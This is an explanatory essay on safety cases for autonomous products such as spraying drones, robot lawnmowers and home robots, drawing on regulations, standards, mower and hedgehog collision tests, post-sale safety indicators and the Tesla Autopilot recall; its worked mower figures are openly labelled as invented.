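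Under Part 108, a farmer could spray fields without keeping the drone in sight. Agricultural uses are eligible for a permit, which is quicker to get than a certificate but covers only lower-risk operations and limits weight and fleet size. The farmer would need approval for the area, a controlled take-off site and a procedure for losing contact with the drone. They would also have to report events such as unplanned landings and losses of control, which would provide some of the accident data that spraying drones now lack. The fact sheet mentions a training programme and a safety management system only for certificates. A farmer with a permit might have little training, so the fallback would matter even more.

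The fallback also has to protect other aircraft. Crop-dusting pilots fly about 10 feet above the ground at up to 140 mph, and their trade association says they can hardly see a drone from the cockpit (AVweb, *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season*). The share of crop-dusting operators who reported at least one unsafe encounter rose from 11% in 2023 to 16% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. These reports come from businesses that may compete with spraying drones, and they cover drones of every kind. More drones or more awareness could explain the increase, but the reports still suggest that such encounters are fairly common.

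Hovering would be the wrong fallback here because it would leave the drone in the aircraft's path. The association advises drone operators to land immediately if a low-flying aircraft is in the area. A drone descending from 3 m at 1 m/s takes three seconds to land, and an aircraft at 140 mph covers about 190 m in that time, so the drone would have to detect the aircraft from further away than that. Part 108 would require drones to avoid aircraft that broadcast their position, but some crop dusters do not broadcast. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) explains that these aircraft would have to give way to drones in certain circumstances, though not, for example, near airports. In those circumstances, the crop-dusting pilot would be responsible for avoiding a drone that is almost impossible to see.

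In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments on this part of the proposal. The final rule may differ from the draft. It was still under White House review on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline. The review began on 10 July.

### The EU's supervisory function

Under the EU's machinery regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, autonomous mobile machinery is also expected to protect people by itself. The regulation defines it as machinery with a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent interaction. But "where relevant", it must have a supervisory function, meaning a device through which a person receives information and alerts from a distance and can give limited orders.

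The regulation limits those orders to stopping the machine, starting it, and moving it to a safe position and state. The supervisor does not have to watch all the time, but the machine must send an alert when a dangerous situation requires intervention. The machine must be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. The control system must perform its safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor gives an order. The machine must either work in an enclosed, protected zone or detect people, animals and obstacles nearby, and the risk assessment may require both.

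Both the European rule and the American proposal give the person a few simple commands and rely on the machine for most of the protection. The European rule is stricter about the connection, because it doesn't allow the machine to run without one. This is a sensible precaution when a trained supervisor is on call. When the supervisor is untrained, the requirement ensures only that a device is connected, and the alert may reach somebody who doesn't know what to do.

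The regulation allows the supervisor to give the machine orders only when the supervisor can see its working area, directly or through a camera, and the protective devices are working. Read literally, this would block a remote stop after the camera fails, when the supervisor may most want to use it. A maker should therefore design the machine to stop by itself as soon as the supervisor loses the picture. The regulation's general emergency-stop rules don't solve this problem, because they don't apply to the travelling function of mobile machinery, which has its own braking rules.

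The regulation does protect consumers. In its preamble, the European Union tells makers to allow for the fact that consumers know less about machinery and have less experience of it than professionals. But several exclusions remove many of the products that untrained people use:

| Product | Does the regulation cover it? |
|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Probably not. It excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's laws on electrical or radio equipment. |
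| Robot lawn mower | Probably. EGMF's *Is this Robotic Mower compliant with EU Directives?*, an industry guide, treated mowers as machinery under the previous law. |
| Humanoid for household chores | Unclear. It depends on whether regulators class the robot as a household appliance. |
| Spraying drone | Mostly not. It excludes means of transport by air but covers machinery mounted on them, which might include the sprayer. |
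| AI agent on a computer | No. An agent has no moving parts, so it is not machinery. |

According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add the AI Act's more detailed requirements for high-risk systems to the machinery rules. Until then, a mower maker has to decide what "where relevant" means for an owner who switches the machine on and goes to work. An app that shows the lawn and offers a stop button might satisfy the text, but an owner in a meeting will not see an alert, so the mower has to be safe without their help.

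## Building and reviewing the case for a home robot

A robot lawnmower does one job, often while its owner is out, and its blade can cut a child's foot. The safety case below covers only that hazard, which is far worse than most of the mower's others. The figures in the case are invented to show how the argument works, but the tests and injury records discussed after it are real.

### The case with an attentive adult

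The top claim is that, in a private garden with an attentive adult present, the blade injures no more than one child a year for every million mowers in use. A "contact" here means an occasion when the mower would reach a child's foot if nobody intervened.

| Claim | Invented figure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Children seldom get in the mower's way. | One contact per 1,000 mower-years | A survey of owners who have young children |
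| The adult stops the mower or moves the child in time. | 90% of contacts prevented | A warning in the manual and a working stop button |
| Guards and sensors keep the blade away from the foot. | Failure in 1% of the remaining contacts | Tests with model feet |
| The guards keep working for the life of the mower. | No rise in the 1% | Wear tests and a yearly inspection by the owner |

*injured children per year = mowers × contacts per mower-year × share the adult misses × share in which the guards fail*

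Without adult supervision, a million mowers would come into contact with children 1,000 times a year. Adults would prevent 900 of these contacts, and the guards would fail in one of the remaining 100, injuring one child. The top claim holds, but it relies on adults to reduce the risk tenfold, and the only evidence that they would is that the maker printed a warning and fitted a button.

### The case without the adult

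If nobody is watching, all 1,000 contacts reach the guards, which fail in ten of them. Bringing injuries back down to one child a year requires guards that fail in only one contact out of 1,000. The new top claim is that the blade injures no more than one child a year per million mowers, even when the owner is out.

| Claim | Invented figure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Children seldom get in the mower's way, even with nobody watching. | One contact per 1,000 mower-years | Logs from a trial in gardens where young children play |
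| Guards and sensors keep the blade away from the foot of any child who can reach the lawn. | Failure in 0.1% of contacts | About 3,000 trials without a cut, varying the size and position of the foot, the slope and the grass |
| The mower detects a worn guard or a broken sensor and refuses to cut. | Included in the 0.1% | Tests with deliberate faults; a self-check at every start |
| No setting that the owner can choose makes the other claims false. | Included in the 0.1% | Tests at the worst settings available |

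The last two claims replace work that the first case left to the owner, who had to inspect the guards and choose sensible settings.

Some owners may watch their mowers. If an adult watches during 20% of mowing hours and prevents 90% of contacts in that time, the adult prevents only 18% of all contacts, and 8.2 children are injured instead of ten. The maker would need data on how often people watch before claiming this reduction.

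The guards don't have to provide the whole improvement. If a camera stopped the blade before 80% of contacts, the guards could fail in one contact out of 200 and still leave one injury a year. This works only if the guards work equally well in the contacts the camera misses. A baby lying in long grass might be hard for the camera to detect and also too low for the guards to keep out, so the maker has to test the guards on the cases the camera misses.

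### What the mower standard tests

The international standard for robot mowers is IEC 60335-2-107, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). An amendment, *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2020), sets out three tests with model feet.

| Test | What the mower is doing | What the tester does | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult's foot | Standing still on a hard, flat surface | Pushes the foot towards the blade from all round the housing, with a force of up to 20 newtons (about the weight of 2 kg) | The foot never enters the blade's path. |
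| Standing child's foot | The same | The same, with a child's foot | The same |
| Kneeling child's foot | Driving itself with the blade turning | Puts the foot in its way, toes first, in up to ten positions | The foot never touches the turning blade. |

The kneeling test is the newest of the three and the most realistic, because the mower is moving and may climb over the foot. IEC (2017) introduced the standing-child test, and the 2020 amendment added the kneeling test. Between the two, the German consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest tested eight mowers with mock feet and fingers. All eight recognised a standing child as an obstacle, but two drove over the feet of a crawling one, according to The Star (2018). The IEC committee recommended that countries wait at least three years before adopting the amendment, so many mowers now in gardens may never have been given the kneeling test. A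 safety case should state which edition its tests followed.

Passing the kneeling test is good evidence that the design has no obvious flaw, but it can't show that the failure rate is as low as one in 1,000. Even if the ten positions were a random sample of real contacts, ten passes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. The test also uses fixed positions and doesn't reproduce a wet, sloping lawn, so the maker needs many more trials in more varied conditions.

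The standard also requires certain controls and sensors to stop the mower's drive. The manual stop and the hand-held controller, if the mower has one, depend on a person. The sensors work without one, responding when the mower lifts or tilts, or when it has pressed against an obstruction for more than ten seconds. The maker can therefore count the lift and tilt sensors in a safety case that doesn't rely on the adult, if they stop the blade soon enough.

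Newer drafts allow other methods. In a draft European amendment, CENELEC (2024) defines an obstruction sensor as one that detects a person or object with or without contact. The summary of a later draft, CENELEC's *EN 50636-2-107:2015/FprA4:2026* (2026), refers to a specification for industrial robots for limits on contact force. Researchers based those limits on tests with adult volunteers, so a mower maker would have to justify applying them to a toddler. IEC is drafting a replacement standard, *Electric motor-operated hand-held tools, transportable tools and lawn and garden machinery* (2026), which covers hazards to "all persons" in normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

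### Injury records

There are good figures for lawnmower injuries in general, but not for injuries from robot mowers. *Children treated for lawn mower-related injuries in US emergency departments, 1990-2014* estimates that 212,258 American children needed emergency treatment over those 25 years, or about 8,500 a year. *Pediatric lawn mower-related injuries and contributing factors for bystander injuries* gives about 10,000 injured children a year, 5% of whom have amputations. The first paper found that the injury rate fell by 59.9% over its study period, but the second cites research finding that it has hardly changed in 40 years.

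Medical Xpress (2018) reports that, among people injured by mowers, children aged four and under were six times more likely than people aged 15 and over to have injured a foot or leg. The researchers suggested that small children run into the garden while a relative is mowing, or catch a foot while riding on the relative's lap.

These figures cannot be used to estimate the contact rate for a robot mower. A person pushes or rides an ordinary mower for perhaps an hour a week, while a robot may work for hours every day with a smaller, lighter blade. The robot may seriously injure fewer children, since nobody can ride on it with a child on their lap, but it runs for longer and with nobody beside it.

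The records cast doubt on the 90% credit for an adult. Koskimäki (2026) describes ten Finnish children, with a median age of four, who had severe mower injuries. Ride-on mowers caused eight of the injuries, and seven children lost a limb or part of one. None of the injured children was operating the mower. In two cases only children were mowing, so in most of the others an adult was probably at the controls and didn't prevent the accident. These cases can't give a prevention rate, because nobody recorded the times when an adult did stop in time. But an adult sitting on the mower has a better chance to intervene than one somewhere in the house.

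### The hedgehog studies

The most detailed published collision tests of robot mowers used hedgehogs. European hedgehogs are declining, and people who care for injured ones suspected that mowers were partly to blame. In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021) drove 18 models at hedgehogs that had died in rescue centres. They tested each model 12 times, using animals of four sizes in three positions.

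No mower, even those with cameras or ultrasonic sensors, detected a hedgehog without touching it, and none detected hedgehogs under 200 g at all. In 36 of the 216 tests, the mower passed over one of these small hedgehogs without visibly injuring it, because the hedgehog lay below the blades. In 45 of the other 180 tests (25%), the blades wounded the body. The wounds ranged from small punctures to severed legs and one partial decapitation.

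Seven of the 18 models never wounded a hedgehog, while one did so in eight of its nine counted tests. Fixed blades caused wounds in 54% of tests, and pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something hard, did so in 14%. But pivoting blades are not enough by themselves, since the worst model had them. The comparison is also less certain than the number of tests (180) might imply, because only five models had fixed blades and those models differed from the rest in other ways, such as motor power.

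These results show that a mower with the safety features required for sale can drive over a small, soft body with its blades turning. The tests used dead hedgehogs, so they don't give an injury rate for children. In some tests the mower rose as it climbed over the hedgehog, which stopped the blades as intended, but in others the blades kept turning. A maker who relies on a lift sensor should find out the size of the smallest hand or foot that would raise the mower enough to trigger it.

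The researchers then tested whether live hedgehogs would get out of the way. In *Facing Danger* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023), they sent a mower without blades towards 50 hedgehogs, twice each, and stopped it before it reached them. The hedgehogs had around 14 seconds to react, but they ran away in only 15% of the tests. The most common response, in 43% of the tests, was to stay hunched in the position the researchers had placed them in. Younger animals were bolder than adults. A safety case that assumed hedgehogs flee would have been wrong most of the time, and an assumption that toddlers move away from a mower needs the same kind of test.

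The team used these responses to identify six positions for a standard safety test. They plan to use 3D-printed hedgehog dummies so that makers can repeat the test on prototypes without dead animals. They also plan to check that the dummies give the same results as real bodies. They want the test included in the European mower standard, along with a label for mowers that pass.

Until then, they advise owners to mow only in daylight and to check the lawn first. Hedgehogs are active mainly at night, so night mowing makes encounters more likely. But an owner who worries about children might mow at night because the children are in bed. A better default would be to mow during the daylight hours when children are least likely to be outside. The maker should work out how the schedule affects both risks before choosing it.

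### Humanoid robots

The mower's safety case is manageable because the maker knows what the mower will do. A humanoid for general chores has no fixed job. The owner of 1X's NEO might want it to unload a dishwasher, which involves handling knives, or tidy a nursery, which puts it beside a baby.

Testing every use separately soon becomes impractical. Suppose a robot can do 50 chores with 20 kinds of object in ten situations, such as a child running past. That makes 10,000 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1% in each one takes 299 trials without a failure, or almost three million trials in all. At one trial a minute, 100 robots working day and night would need about three weeks, and people would have to set up the scenes. A change to the robot's software might mean repeating much of the work.

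A more practical safety case relies on limits that apply to every chore, such as weak motors and a ban on picking up knives or hot liquids. The maker could also start with a short list of permitted chores and add another only when the evidence for it is ready.

Falling is harder to limit. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather ranks it as the main safety concern with humanoids and notes that no current standard fully covers the risks of a robot that has to balance. NEO weighs about 30 kg, so it has 15 joules of kinetic energy when walking at 1 m/s. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, a complete fall releases about 265 joules. Only part of that energy would go into a person underneath, but walking more slowly would barely reduce the total. Cutting the power stops a mower but makes a humanoid collapse, so a humanoid's fallback might have to be sitting or kneeling down, and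 the maker has to show that it can do this safely near a small child.

### The state of the home robot standards

Two standards under development cover much of what a home robot maker has to consider, and neither applies to lawnmowers.

ISO 13482, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2014, covers robots that help people in daily life. ISO registered the final draft of a new edition in July 2025, according to *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, and still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026. IEC 63682, which covers indoor household robots, is at an earlier stage. The British standards body BSI released *Robots for household and similar use* (2026) for comment in January, and the German version, VDE's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), was open to objections until 15 July.

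BSI's *Household and similar electrical appliances*, which appears to be the original proposal for the same IEC standard, says that manufacturers are giving familiar appliances more and more autonomy. The proposal excludes robots covered by ISO 13482. A humanoid would therefore probably fall under the ISO standard, and an ordinary appliance that can move around by itself would fall under the IEC one.

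The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers robots for users "irrespective of age or capability" (BSI, *BS EN ISO 13482*), and the German draft of IEC 63682 covers foreseeable hazards to "all persons". Makers often take figures from older standards, such as how fast people move towards a hazard. A footnote in the published draft of the ISO revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), requires makers to consider whether these figures suit the robot's intended users, especially elderly people and children.

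To decide how reliable a robot's controls must be, the draft also has makers consider how severe an injury would be, how likely it is, and whether the person could avoid it. The requirement is lower if the person could avoid the injury, much as it is under the car industry's controllability rating. A maker who rates avoidance for a healthy adult would set the requirement too low for a baby or for someone who uses a walking frame.

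The draft revision of ISO (2014) may give pets less protection. It limits its scope "primarily to human safety", whereas the 2014 version included domestic animals "where appropriate".

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a South Korean institute, criticises the revision in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Lee argues that a robot and the people around it change each other's behaviour, so testing the robot alone cannot show whether it is safe. For example, a robot might make an old man step back and lose his balance just by approaching him. Lee says the revision acknowledges such hazards but sets no binding criteria or test methods for them and provides no enforcement.

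The point about enforcement is weak, because ISO standards are voluntary and governments are responsible for enforcement. The draft does have an annex linking its requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, which authorities can enforce. The point about tests is stronger, because the draft's sections on verifying robots' autonomous decisions and people's awareness of robots may not include tests with a clear pass mark. The mower standard shows how much a specific test can help. It tells makers to put a model foot in front of a moving mower, which is hard to misunderstand.

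Lee also opposes making home robots safe by narrowing their operating domain, because children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home, and a home robot must be safe around more than healthy adults in tidy rooms. This argument is right about people and rooms, which the maker cannot control, but weaker for chores, which it can restrict. For example, the maker can stop the robot from carrying boiling water in a kitchen where there may be toddlers.

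Lee also asks who decides what counts as normal behaviour. Older adults are among the main intended users of care robots, but the working groups writing the standard do not systematically include them. Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* describes a report with similar concerns, which found that existing standards do not adequately cover homes with children, pets and untrained users. The report recommends basing national rules on standards such as ISO 13482 and enforcing them through legislation and certification.

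### Signs of a weak safety case

A reviewer should try to show that the top claim is false. These signs suggest where to start.

| Sign | What the reviewer should ask for |
|---|---|
| The safety case gives credit for warnings. | The risk with that credit removed |
| The people in the user tests work for the maker. | New tests with people like the buyers |
| One person counts as two safeguards, such as a parent who keeps the child away and also presses the stop button. | A single combined figure for that parent |
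| "Complies with the standard" supports a claim that the standard does not test. | A list that matches each claim with a particular test and edition |
| Advertisements show the product outside its operating domain, such as a mower working while children play nearby. | Evidence for the use in the advertisement |
| Every test passed. | A record of failed tests and what the maker changed afterwards |
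| An important figure has no source. | The result if that figure is ten times worse |
| The maker set the acceptable risk after calculating the actual risk. | A dated record of who chose the level and why |

The invented mower case has one of these faults even without the adult. Its contact rate of one per 1,000 mower-years matters as much as the guards' failure rate, and the maker could not confirm it before selling the mower. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher would take about 3,000 mower-years without a contact, or ten years with 300 mowers.

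A year of that trial without a contact would support only the claim that contacts happen less than about once per 100 mower-years. A million mowers might then have 10,000 contacts a year. If the limit is one injured child a year, the guards could fail in no more than one of those contacts. Proving that would take about 30,000 tests. The maker could automate most of them with a jig that places model feet in front of a mower. It could also make a cut physically unlikely by setting the blade further inside the housing, or use a blade too light to do serious harm. Or it could sell a small number of mowers first and collect contact data before selling more.

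The maker also needs to justify setting the acceptable level at one injured child a year. It might argue that the robot replaces a ride-on mower that injures more children, which is a fair argument if the owner gets rid of the old mower and the maker has injury rates for both. If the robot replaces a push mower that the owner used only when the children were indoors, the robot could injure more children than the mower did.

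### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to the whole approach. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that confirmation bias will lead people who set out to show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She wants engineers to look instead for ways a system could be unsafe, as they would in a good hazard analysis.

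Her best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that belief. The writers had left many hazards open or unclassified, but the customer came away thinking the work was essentially complete.

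Haddon-Cave recommended that Britain keep safety cases but make them shorter and clearer, and have people who know the equipment write them. He also suggested renaming them "risk cases" to direct attention to what might go wrong. The new name alone is unlikely to change much, but a short document at least makes it harder to hide an unresolved hazard.

Another reply is that the alternatives have the same problem, since a maker who only has to pass a fixed list of tests can also stop looking for danger after passing them. Before 2020, a mower maker could meet the IEC standard without asking what would happen to a kneeling child. Having to write a safety case for "any child who can reach the lawn" should have led the maker to ask, though a biased writer might still have ignored the question.

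John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University developed a different way to build a safety case, called eliminative argumentation, in which the writer lists reasons to doubt each claim and gains confidence only by ruling them out. For the claim that the mower's guards protect a child's foot, the doubts might include a baby lying flat, a wet slope that makes the mower slide, and a guard that an owner has broken. Any doubt the writer cannot rule out stays in the document, where a reviewer can see it.

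This answers much, but not all, of Leveson's objection. The list of doubts depends on the imagination and honesty of whoever writes it, and a maker with a launch date has reasons to keep it short. The maker should therefore give the job to people whose success depends on finding failures, for example by paying a separate team for each new way it finds to get a model foot under the blade. Controlled comparisons provide little evidence on whether products with safety cases hurt fewer people than products without them, so the choice of whether to use safety cases rests mostly on such arguments and on individual accidents.

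### Who can check a safety case for the buyer

Someone buying a robot mower cannot judge the results of 3,000 trials involving a foot, and makers rarely publish their safety cases, so somebody else has to review the safety case on the buyer's behalf.

An independent assessor can read the full document and question the engineers, but formal independence doesn't guarantee a thorough review. Haddon-Cave found that the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, the defence company QinetiQ, had endorsed the work without checking it properly. An assessor who depends on the maker for future contracts also has a reason to be lenient. It would help if a regulator chose the assessor, and if the assessor had to repeat some of the tests and publish any remaining doubts.

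The EU's machinery regulation lets makers assess most machinery themselves, but an outside body has to assess machinery whose safety functions depend on machine learning that changes its own behaviour. That requirement could apply to some home robots, if the regulation covers them at all, but probably not to a mower that relies on fixed guards and simple sensors.

Consumer organisations test products independently of the maker, though they don't see the safety case. In its 2018 crawling-child test, Stiftung Warentest found a serious fault that the tests in the international standard of the time did not cover. In a later round, described by the online retailer Galaxus, the testers checked the stop button and used a child's test foot, as well as a wooden stick 4 cm thick and 55 cm long to represent a child's arm.

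Safety made up only 10% of the overall score in that round. With a simple weighted average, a mower that scored 90 out of 100 on everything else and zero on safety would still get 81. According to the Galaxus article's headline, mowers flunked because of safety problems, so Stiftung Warentest evidently does not let good mowing make up for a dangerous blade, and any rating for products that can injure children needs the same rule.

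Consumer testers with a few copies of each model can find a fault that appears in one trial out of four, but not one that appears in one out of 1,000. Their ratings also go out of date when the maker changes the software. Consumer tests are therefore best at exposing bad products, and an assessor has to check the claims about rare failures.

The maker could help buyers by putting a few facts from the safety case on the box. For a mower, these could include whether the safety case depends on an adult watching, which sizes and positions of a child's foot the maker tested, and whether the mower passed a hedgehog test. Parents could then tell whether a mower is meant to be safe when they aren't watching it, without having to understand the safety argument.

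## Checking the case after the product is sold

A maker can test some claims properly only after customers have bought the product. The mower maker could not confirm how often children get in the mower's way until thousands of mowers were in use in customers' gardens. Other claims are true at sale but become false later because guards wear out, an update changes the software, or owners find new uses for the machine. The maker therefore has to keep comparing the safety case with what happens in people's homes, and should decide beforehand which results would show that a claim is false.

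### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products from the American standards organisation UL, requires makers to do this with safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) takes self-driving road vehicles as its main example, and the current edition, from UL (2023), is also about vehicles. Makers of home robots and AI agents would have to write their own indicators, such as these four with invented thresholds:

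| Product and claim | Indicator | The claim is false if there is |
|---|---|---|
| Home robot: it detects people before it touches them. | Firm contacts that its camera did not predict | More than one per 1,000 hours |
| Home robot: when it cannot continue, it reaches a safe position by itself. | Fallbacks that end in a fall | More than one per 100 fallbacks |
| AI agent: it seldom deletes files that the user wants. | Jobs after which the user restores a deleted file | More than one per 1,000 jobs |
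| AI agent: the stop control works. | New steps that begin after the user has pressed stop | Even one |

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, which count warning signs. Restored files are a lagging indicator, while unpredicted contacts are a leading one because most of them hurt nobody. Under UL 4600, a maker cannot rely on lagging indicators alone, since somebody may already be seriously hurt by the time they cross a threshold.

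An indicator can only disprove a claim. Someone who never notices a missing folder will not restore it, so the third indicator could stay below its threshold while the agent destroys files. Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators too. If robots are injuring people and no leading indicator has crossed its threshold, the maker is measuring the wrong things.

The maker also has to respond in time. It can slow the robots down, restrict where they work, withdraw them all from use or correct the software. It should also correct the safety case. Choosing the response in advance saves time. For instance, the maker could commit to halving the robots' top speed as soon as the number of unpredicted contacts crosses the threshold, and to restoring it only after finding the cause.

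### How much an injury-free period proves

Suppose the safety case claims that a home robot causes less than one injury per million hours of use. By the same reasoning as the zero-failure formula for user tests, a period without a reported injury supports this limit with 95% confidence:

*upper bound on the injury rate = 3 ÷ (hours of use × share of injuries that owners report)*

If owners report every injury, the maker needs 3 million hours without an injury to support a limit of one per million hours. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each running 1,000 hours a year, reaches that total in 3.6 months. If owners report only one injury in ten, 3 million hours without a reported injury support only a weaker limit of ten injuries per million hours.

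| Situation | Upper bound after 3 million hours | Time for 10,000 robots to support one per million |
|---|---|---|
| Owners report every injury, and there are none. | 1 per million hours | 3.6 months |
| Owners report every injury, and there is one. | 1.6 per million hours | 5.7 months |
| Owners report one injury in ten, and the maker hears of none. | 10 per million hours | 3 years |
| The claim is about homes with small children, which account for a fifth of the hours. Owners there report every injury, and there are none. | 5 per million hours | 18 months |

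The injury rate in the first few months is also weak evidence of the risk to later buyers. The first people to buy a home robot may be enthusiasts who enjoy watching it work, and the rate could rise when less attentive people start buying it.

### Why users under-report and what the machine can record

Nobody seems to have measured what share of injuries the owners of home robots report, but it is probably low. A person who trips over a robot may blame their own clumsiness. Others do not notice the harm, do not know that the maker wants to hear about it, or think they were at fault and will be blamed. An injured visitor may not know who made the robot. Trained operators can fail to report for the same reasons, but they are more likely to recognise a fault and to have an employer who expects a report.

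Automatic records help, but they also have gaps. Tesla's cars can send crash data to the company without the owner doing anything. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined these data while investigating Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla receives data mostly on crashes that set off an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device. Airbags inflate in 18% of the crashes that US police record, so a maker that counted only airbag crashes would miss more than four in five. The car also needs a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna to send the data. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes for which Tesla had received no automatic data.

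Reports can also arrive late. NHTSA opened an audit in 2025 because Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). With such delays, a maker could appear to complete its 3.6 months without an injury because the reports had not yet come in.

More detailed records tell the maker more about an accident, but also more about the household.

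| What the product records | What the maker can learn | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|
| A robot's contact forces, falls, fallbacks and software version | How often something goes wrong | Low, although running times can show when people are at home |
| Video of the seconds before a firm contact | Whether the robot hit a person or a chair, and whether it could have seen them | High, especially for children and visitors |
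| Counts of an agent's deletions, the user's restorations and presses of the stop control | How often the agent damages files or ignores a stop | Low |
| File names and the text of commands | Why the agent chose the wrong file | High, since a file name can reveal an illness or a divorce |

Some products collect far more data than a safety case needs. The Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot* describes a children's robot whose maker could record what a child said, whether the child hugged the robot and what the company inferred about the child's development, none of which is needed to count firm contacts.

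Video is harder to give up because it may be the only way to find the cause of a contact. The robot could store just the last minute of video on board and send a clip only after a firm contact, if the owner agrees. If 40% of owners agree, the maker will understand the causes of at most 40% of these contacts, but it can still count all of them.

The maker can also use these counts to estimate how many injuries go unreported. It could phone a random sample of owners whose robots recorded a firm contact and ask whether anybody was hurt. If the calls uncover 20 injuries and the owners had reported only two of them, about one in ten injuries is being reported. The estimate would leave out injuries that involve no contact, such as when someone falls while stepping out of the robot's way.

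### Which claims an update reopens

The evidence in a safety case comes from particular versions of the product. UL 4600 therefore requires makers to record which version each measurement came from and to control the risks of software updates. A claim needs a new argument if its evidence came from a part that has changed, or if a change to the product makes one of the claim's assumptions false.

| Change | Claims to argue again | Evidence that still holds |
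|---|---|---|
| A new AI model inside an agent | How often the agent makes mistakes, how many of them an automated check catches, and whether users understand the agent's plans | Tests of limits outside the model, such as a store that keeps deleted files for 30 days |
| A different default setting | How many users keep each setting, and the average risk across all users | The measured risk under each setting |
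| A new feature, such as carrying hot drinks | Every claim about a hazard that the feature affects, including the claim that the robot can stop safely | Measurements of parts that have not changed, such as the force of the motors |

The first row is another reason to put limits outside the model. A developer that replaces the model every few months has to retest the model's behaviour each time, but the storage service will still block any attempt to empty the store.

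Frequent updates also interrupt the count of injury-free hours. If the maker changes the robot's behaviour every month, 10,000 robots run each version for about 830,000 hours, which supports a limit no lower than 3.6 injuries per million hours. The maker can combine the hours from several versions only if it can argue that the updates did not affect the hazard.

Releasing an update to a few customers first is sensible, but it will reveal only common faults. A hundred robots together run for about 8,300 hours in a month. If nothing goes wrong, the maker can rule out faults that occur more often than about once in 2,800 hours, but that is far too little data to confirm an injury rate of one per million hours. Leading indicators such as bumps are more useful at this stage because they are much more common than injuries.

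In a household, the maker has to tell users what an update changes, and a safety case should assume that nobody there reads release notes. The maker can install an update without asking if it only tightens limits and does not take away something users rely on for safety. A new ability should stay off until the owner has seen what it does and switched it on. If an update lets a robot open doors, for example, the robot could explain this the first time it reaches a closed one. A message on the robot reaches more of the family than a message on one parent's phone.

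Changed controls need the most care, because experienced users will keep doing what used to work. The Minamisoma redesign made the drone safer, but it also changed how far a pilot had to push the stick. A maker can test its message by giving an update to people who already know the old control, then watching a week later to see whether they use the new one correctly.

### The Tesla Autopilot recall of December 2023

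On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls did too little to prevent drivers from misusing it. Autopilot combines cruise control with automatic steering, and the driver has to supervise it constantly.

The recall followed a long investigation. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489 that lacked data, were another driver's fault or had little to do with the investigation. In 211 of the other 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road, and in 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role.

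Recordings from the cars show how little some drivers were supervising them. In 59 of 109 frontal crashes with enough data, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. In 82% of 135 crashes, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet these drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on whether they were engaged. A safety case that used those checks as its indicator would have wrongly shown that the drivers were supervising.

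Tesla's remedy was a software update in five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

| Problem | Change | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers switch off the steering by accident while the cruise control stays on. | A setting that makes an accidental override switch off both, so the car slows noticeably | It is off by default on recalled cars, and drivers can switch it on or off even while driving. |
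| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways. | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls | Drivers can still use it there. |
| Drivers stop paying attention just after switching Autopilot on. | Closer monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later changed how sensitive this monitoring is. |
| Drivers repeatedly ignore the road. | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns | It comes only after repeated lapses. |
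| Drivers miss the alerts. | Larger text, higher on the screen | The driver still has to notice it. |

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed the investigation and opened another, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, to examine whether the update worked. By then it knew of 20 crashes in updated cars, including crashes of all three types. Its test centre had also covered the camera that watches the driver and found no difference in when the warnings began under the old and new software.

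The crash counts do not settle whether the recall made the cars safer. The rate appeared to fall sharply, from about 17 crashes of these types a month (216 counted by NHTSA in the year or so to August 2023) to fewer than five a month (20 in the four and a half months after the recall). But the later count was preliminary and left out cars that did not yet have the update, and some reports may have been late. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven each week with and without the update, which would allow a fair comparison.

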